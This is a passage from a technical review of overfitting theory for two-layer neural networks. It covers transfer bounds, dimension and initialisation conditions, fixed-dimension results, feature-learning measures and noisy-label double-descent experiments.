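The copied filters add the shared signal to the numerator and the noise memorised in the first task to the denominator. Transfer leads to a low error, even where direct training fails, if

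a²n₁‖s‖⁴/(σ₁²σ₂²d)

is large enough. For example, let d = 10⁸, n₁ = 10,000, n₂ = 100, a = 1/2 and σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, and let s and t₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 20. Transfer then raises the quantity that controls the error from 0.64 to about 15. If the second signal had the same total length but the tasks shared nothing, transfer would lower it to about 0.025, because the copied filters would contribute only noise.

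The paper proves that transfer does harm if

‖s + t₂‖²/‖s‖² ≥ a·n₁σ₂²/(n₂σ₁²),

provided that the right-hand side is itself large. In the example it is 50, so the condition holds if the shared part makes up at most 2% of the signal's squared length. A larger or cleaner first data set can then make matters worse, because the copied filters become longer without containing much useful signal.

In a simulation with no shared signal, transfer reduced test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, copying weights from a 101-layer residual network into a 34-layer one raised accuracy on 20 classes from 68.35% to 70.95% when the first task had 40 other classes. When the first task had 80 other classes, accuracy rose to 80.35%. This agrees with the prediction that a larger n₁ helps, but the extra classes also made the first task more varied, which may account for part of the gain.

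## Judging how far a result applies

The quickest way to judge a theorem about training is to put the numbers of a real problem into its conditions. CIFAR-10 is convenient, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. If the numbers don't satisfy a condition, we can ask where the proof would fail without it, and whether anyone has weakened it.

### Dimension and sample size

Cao and colleagues require the dimension d to be at least of order mᵃnᵇ, where a is the larger of 2 and 4/(q − 2), and b is the larger of 4 and (2q − 2)/(q − 2). For q = 3, both exponents are 4. With m = 10 filters per class and n = 100 examples, d must be at least of order 10⁴ × 10⁸ = 10¹², ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same m and n, the requirement is 10¹⁰ for q = 4 and 10²⁰ for q = 2.5.

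The exponents come from two limits on the starting weights. Suppose the noise vectors are longer than the signal. A filter's typical starting response to a noise vector must then be at least n/√d, or interference from other noise vectors could cancel it. For q = 3, the response must also be at most 1/(m²n), so that the random part of the filter stays harmless later in the proof. At d = 10,000, the lower limit is 1 and the upper limit is 0.0001, so no starting weights satisfy both. The limits only meet at d = 10¹².

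For the ordinary ReLU, Kou and colleagues need d to be at least of order n², so d = 3,072 allows about 55 training images. With more images, overlaps between their backgrounds could outweigh each example's own contribution.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, need d to be only a constant times n. Like Frei and colleagues, they add the signal to the noise and use a leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is α. They consider all the noise vectors at once instead of comparing them in pairs. Any combination of 100 noise vectors of length about 1, with weights whose squares add up to 1, has a length between about 0.9 and 1.1 if d = 10,000, and between about 0.5 and 1.5 if d = 400. So no combination nearly cancels, even when d is far below n² = 10,000.

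The rest of their proof compares the lengths of weight vectors. If the signal makes up a fifth of each input's squared length and 5 of 100 labels are wrong, a linear classifier that fits every label through the noise alone needs a weight vector of length about 11, ignoring constants. One that uses the signal, and the noise only to fit the 5 wrong labels, needs a length of about 3.4. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the hinge loss stops after finitely many steps with weights not much longer than the shortest possible ones, so the network must have used the signal.

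With k wrong labels, the error on correctly labelled new examples is at most exp(−Cα²d/k), and a matching lower bound has the form exp(−C′d/(αk)). Signal strength appears in neither bound. A stronger signal also makes wrong labels harder to fit, so the network must memorise more noise to override it. If d and k both grow in proportion to n, the error stays at a constant level, so it vanishes only if d is much larger than k.

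The theorem also has conditions that the ReLU results don't. The number of wrong labels can be at most of order α²n, so the theorem doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU, for which α = 0. The data must also be linearly separable. In this model, they are separable whichever labels are wrong if there are at least as many dimensions as examples, but CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as dimensions. The proof describes the trained network but not the order in which it learned the signal and the noise.

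### Small starting weights and a fixed output layer

With large starting weights, a network can fit its training data while its filters barely change direction, as Chizat and colleagues found in experiments. Proofs therefore assume small starting weights, often much smaller than those used in practice. PyTorch's default gives each weight of a filter a standard deviation of 1/√(3d). If σ_p = 1, a filter's typical starting response to a noise vector is then about 0.58, whatever the dimension d. Cao and colleagues limit this response to 0.0001 for 100 examples and 10 filters per class. Kou and colleagues found both benign and harmful overfitting in simulations with PyTorch's default weights, so neither seems to require such small values.

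Fixing the output layer keeps the direction of every push constant. In *Initialization Matters*, Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network. They found that if the output weights start large, the hidden layer grows quickly while the output layer hardly changes, much as if it were fixed. If they start small, the hidden layer first grows until it reaches a certain ratio to the output layer, and then both grow together at that ratio. In both cases, they give nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the test error, so benign overfitting doesn't depend on a fixed output layer.

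A simple calculation suggests that a fixed output layer is a poor approximation for a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons and PyTorch's default initialisation. For a neuron with filter w, output weight a and no bias, gradient descent with very small steps keeps ‖w‖² − a² constant. At the start of training, ‖w‖ is about 0.58 and a is about 0.13. By the time ‖w‖ has doubled, a has grown to about 1.0, nearly eight times its starting value.

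### Noise that differs between classes

The standard model draws the backgrounds of every class from the same distribution, so a memorised background can't help classify a new photograph. But in real photographs, cars tend to be on roads and cats are often on sofas. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* therefore gives each class its own noise distribution. A background of class k is Aₖζ, where ζ is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1 and the matrix Aₖ determines how that class's backgrounds vary.

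If the signal is strong enough, the network classifies new examples correctly, as before. But the theorem also gives a second way to reach a low error, which depends on the noise correlation ratio

Γ = nₖ‖AₖᵀAₖ‖² / (nⱼ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖²).

Here nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The ratio Γ compares the overlap among the backgrounds of class k to their overlap with the backgrounds of class j. If Γ is large for every other class j, the filters for class k respond more strongly than the other filters to new backgrounds from class k. If all classes have the same noise and the same number of examples, Γ is 1 and the memorised backgrounds give no such advantage.

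Backgrounds that differ between classes carry information about the label, so this "noise" is really a weaker feature that the network can learn from many examples. The result applies only to "long-tailed" examples, meaning those whose background produces an unusually strong response in the correct class's filters. This definition selects photographs on which memorisation is likely to help, although the proof still has to show that the other classes' filters respond less.

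In simulations with five classes, 100 examples per class and 1,000 dimensions, test accuracy was nearly optimal at high values of Γ even when the signal was almost zero. The theorem requires more than ten times as many neurons as training examples, which here means over 5,000. The simulated network had 100 neurons, so the effect can also occur outside the theorem's conditions.

The evidence from real images is less direct. The paper scored each training image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 by how much it changed the estimated covariance of its class. Removing high-scoring images reduced test accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. However, high-scoring images tend to be unusual and may be useful for reasons other than their memorised backgrounds.

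### Does a good network have to fit its training data?

Most of the theorems follow training until the loss is close to zero. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a linear regression problem in which near-zero loss is the wrong goal, even though every label is correct. The signal has variance 100, and each of 50,000 noise directions has variance 1. All the training examples have the label 1 and the same signal, but their noise vectors are perpendicular to one another.

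Their formulas give the following squared errors for 50 training examples. Both predictors are sums of training inputs, the form gradient descent produces when it starts from zero.

| Predictor | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| Fits the training data exactly | 0 | 0.83 |
| Lowest test error | 81 | 0.09 |

The best predictor outputs 10 on every training example instead of 1. Each training input contains far more noise than signal, and the predictor responds strongly to the noise vectors it was built from. New inputs contain different noise, so they don't produce this response. Ranade and Sahai show that SGD can find such predictors if it uses a large learning rate and processes each example only once.

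The theorems on classification largely avoid this problem. The predictor that fits the training data recovers only 9% of the signal's size, so its squared error is large. But on a new example labelled 1 or −1, its response to the signal is about three times its typical response to the noise, so the predicted sign is nearly always right. Training to near-zero loss therefore needs more careful justification in a theorem about squared error than in one about the 0-1 loss.

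### Harmful overfitting in fixed dimension

A camera's resolution fixes the input dimension d, so the number of examples n exceeds d once its owner takes enough photographs. This is a more basic objection to the high-dimensional theorems than the size of their constants. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) studied functions that fit every noisy label exactly and are nearly as smooth as possible. They measured smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. In a fixed dimension, the error of every such function exceeds the best possible error by at least a fixed amount, however many examples there are.

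If n training points fill a region of fixed dimension, each has a neighbourhood of about 1/n of the volume. A smooth function that is wrong at a training point is also wrong in part of that point's neighbourhood. If the function fits noisy labels at a constant fraction of the points, it is therefore wrong over a constant share of the volume. In the high-dimensional theorems, by contrast, a new input's background hardly overlaps with any memorised one.

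The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent, so it doesn't show that a trained network is one of these smooth functions. Its lower bound on excess error also weakens quickly for less smooth functions. In three dimensions, when the norm uses squared derivatives up to second order, the bound is 64 times lower for a function with twice the smallest norm than for the smoothest function. The paper also cites Kornowski and colleagues (2023), whose result is closer to trained networks. They found that two-layer networks overfit benignly when the dimension d is above about n² log n, but in one dimension their error only stays moderate.

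*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that benign overfitting is possible in any fixed dimension of 2 or more. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the network has two groups of neurons. A small share of the neurons start with Gaussian weights and learn the overall trend. Each of the others responds only to inputs in a tiny cap of the sphere around a random centre. These neurons fit the remaining errors with spikes so narrow that a new input almost never lands on one. As the number of training examples grows, both the training error and the excess test error go to zero.

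This construction needs a very large network. For 1,000 examples in three dimensions and a failure probability of 10%, the formula gives each cap a radius of about 0.00005 on a sphere of radius 1. A network would need about 2 billion neurons to have, on average, one that responds to a given training point. The analysis uses the squared loss and the kernel regime, in which the neurons' weights hardly change during training. It therefore shows that benign overfitting is possible in fixed dimension, but not that networks achieve it by learning features.

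### Strength and quality of features

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) object that theories of feature learning measure how much a network's features change, not whether the new features are useful. Their own measure of usefulness is the feature learning gap, the test error of the network's kernel version minus that of the network itself.

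One test of the usual measures compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Features learned from shuffled labels can't help on new data, so a measure of feature quality should distinguish the two cases. The change in the neural tangent kernel failed to distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

They also used "staircase" functions, sums of products in which each term adds a new variable. For these functions, the kernel changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly changed the test error.

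Another measure, feature dimensionality, shows how far each feature has a hidden dimension to itself. With 20,000 examples, the network trained on true labels had a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the one trained on shuffled labels had a test loss of 6.4. The measure gave the expected result in the first layer, but in the last layer the shuffled-label network showed the pattern that people associate with feature learning and the true-label network did not.

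The signal-noise decomposition answers part of this objection. A network that memorises backgrounds has large values of ρ, while one that learns the signal has a large γ, even if their weights change by the same amount. These coefficients describe the direction of the change as well as its size, so they can predict test error. But μ is unknown for real photographs, so researchers usually have only the kind of measures that Göring and colleagues criticise.

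*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) avoids μ by assuming no data model. It splits the possible changes in a network's training outputs into directions along which training reduces the loss, called the signal channel, and directions along which the loss stays the same, called the reservoir. The paper proves that errors in the reservoir can't affect predictions on new data, even if the kernel changes during training. In one experiment, the kernel's change peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size, and the changes in training outputs still predicted those in test outputs with a correlation of 0.991.

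Litman and Guo explain benign overfitting by saying that label noise sits in the reservoir. But for the squared loss, their equations imply that an error in the reservoir never shrinks during training. A network that has fitted all its wrong labels therefore has no label noise left in the reservoir. For such a network, they have to rely on their other argument, that the random pushes from small batches average out in SGD while the signal accumulates. That argument needs extra assumptions about how stable the gradients are when training examples change.

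### Double descent with noisy labels

Researchers can look for signal learning and memorisation in trained networks without knowing μ if they flip some labels themselves. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, did this to study double descent over training time, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again. They changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to a different class and used Adam to train three fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. They trained the largest for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and the others for a million.

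They followed the training loss separately for correctly and wrongly labelled images. The largest network went through three phases:

- Up to epoch 100, it learned only the correct labels.
- From epoch 100 to about 7,000, it also learned the wrong labels, and the test loss rose.
- After about epoch 7,000, when it fitted the wrong labels well, the test loss fell again.

The medium network also learned the correct labels first, up to epoch 100, as did the small one, up to epoch 300. By the end, both fitted the training data about as well as the largest network. But the medium network's test loss levelled off, and the small network's rose and did not fall again.

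To see how a network can fit both correct and wrong labels, Kubo and colleagues compared its hidden activations (the outputs of its neurons). For each layer, they averaged the activations over all frogs labelled "frog" and over all frogs with another label, then calculated the cosine between the two averages. They did the same for every class. The cosines fell during training, most strongly in the layers near the output. The fall began at about epoch 1,000 in the medium and large networks and at about epoch 30,000 in the small one. In each network, the loss on wrongly labelled images started to drop steeply at about the same time as the cosines began to fall.

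The two-patch model predicts such a separation. Suppose there is one filter per class and every frog produces a signal response of 1 in the "frog" filter. A frog labelled "truck" also produces a memorised response of ρ in the "truck" filter, and the network outputs "truck" once ρ exceeds 1. At ρ = 1, the cosine between this image's activations and those of a correctly labelled frog is 0.71. But the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so in the average over all mislabelled frogs each of the other filters has a response of only ρ/9, and the cosine between the averages is still 0.95. Individual images can therefore be widely separated even when the measured cosine drops only slightly.

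Separation doesn't explain the second fall in test loss, because the medium network separated the two groups about as well as the largest and had no second fall. Kubo and colleagues also found a neuron in the second hidden layer of the largest network that responded more than ten times as strongly as is typical for that layer. It became prominent at about the time the test loss began to fall again, and the strength of its response depended on what the image showed, not on the assigned label. The researchers suggest that this neuron compresses the important patterns into a small part of the network and leaves the rest free to memorise. Similar neurons appeared late in training in the other two networks, neither of which had a second fall in test loss, so the link may be a coincidence.

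They also compared the networks' activations on test images with those on training images. In the two larger networks, activations on correctly classified test images resembled those on correctly labelled training images, with a cosine close to 1, and activations on misclassified test images resembled those on wrongly labelled training images. Near the output, this is partly automatic, because similar outputs require similar activations.

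Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting. Its falling test loss shows that it improved after fitting the wrong labels, but the theorems' definition of benign overfitting also requires a test error close to the best possible. The order in which the networks learned the labels agrees with the two-stage theorem of Han and colleagues. Montanari and Urbani's analysis matches the later behaviour of the smallest network, where the test error rises as the network fits the label noise, but it does not include a later recovery like the largest network's.

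### Which predictions experiments can test

Researchers can test some predictions on real images by flipping labels. Other predictions require a known pattern, which researchers can add to the images, as Li, Wei and Ma did with a 7 × 7 pixel patch. The remaining predictions concern quantities that exist only in the artificial data.

| Prediction | Where researchers can test it |
|---|---|
| Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones if the signal is strong enough | Real images with flipped labels |
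| Stronger noise makes memorisation more harmful | Real images with added noise |
| Filters turn towards the signal | Images with a known added pattern |
| Test error depends on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) | Artificial data, or a known pattern beside artificial noise |
| γ never decreases when all labels are correct | Artificial data |
| γ stays of the order of SNR² times the sum of the positive ρ | Artificial data |

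A successful test of the first two predictions is only weak evidence for the mechanism in the proofs, because any account in which shared patterns produce stronger gradients than individual details would also predict that networks learn correct labels first. A more specific prediction is that the number of images needed falls as the fourth power of the signal length. To test this, experimenters could place a known pattern next to a patch of Gaussian noise, vary the pattern's strength and the number of images, and check whether doubling the strength gives the same test error with one-sixteenth as many images.

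The claim that networks fit wrong labels by memorising backgrounds can also be tested directly on photographs. An experimenter could take the background from a training photograph of a car mislabelled "cat" and put a new car in front of it. If the network has memorised that background, it should classify the image as "cat" more often than when the same car appears in front of a new background. The experimenter would repeat the test with a second network trained on the same photographs with the correct labels, because some backgrounds might look like a cat's surroundings anyway.
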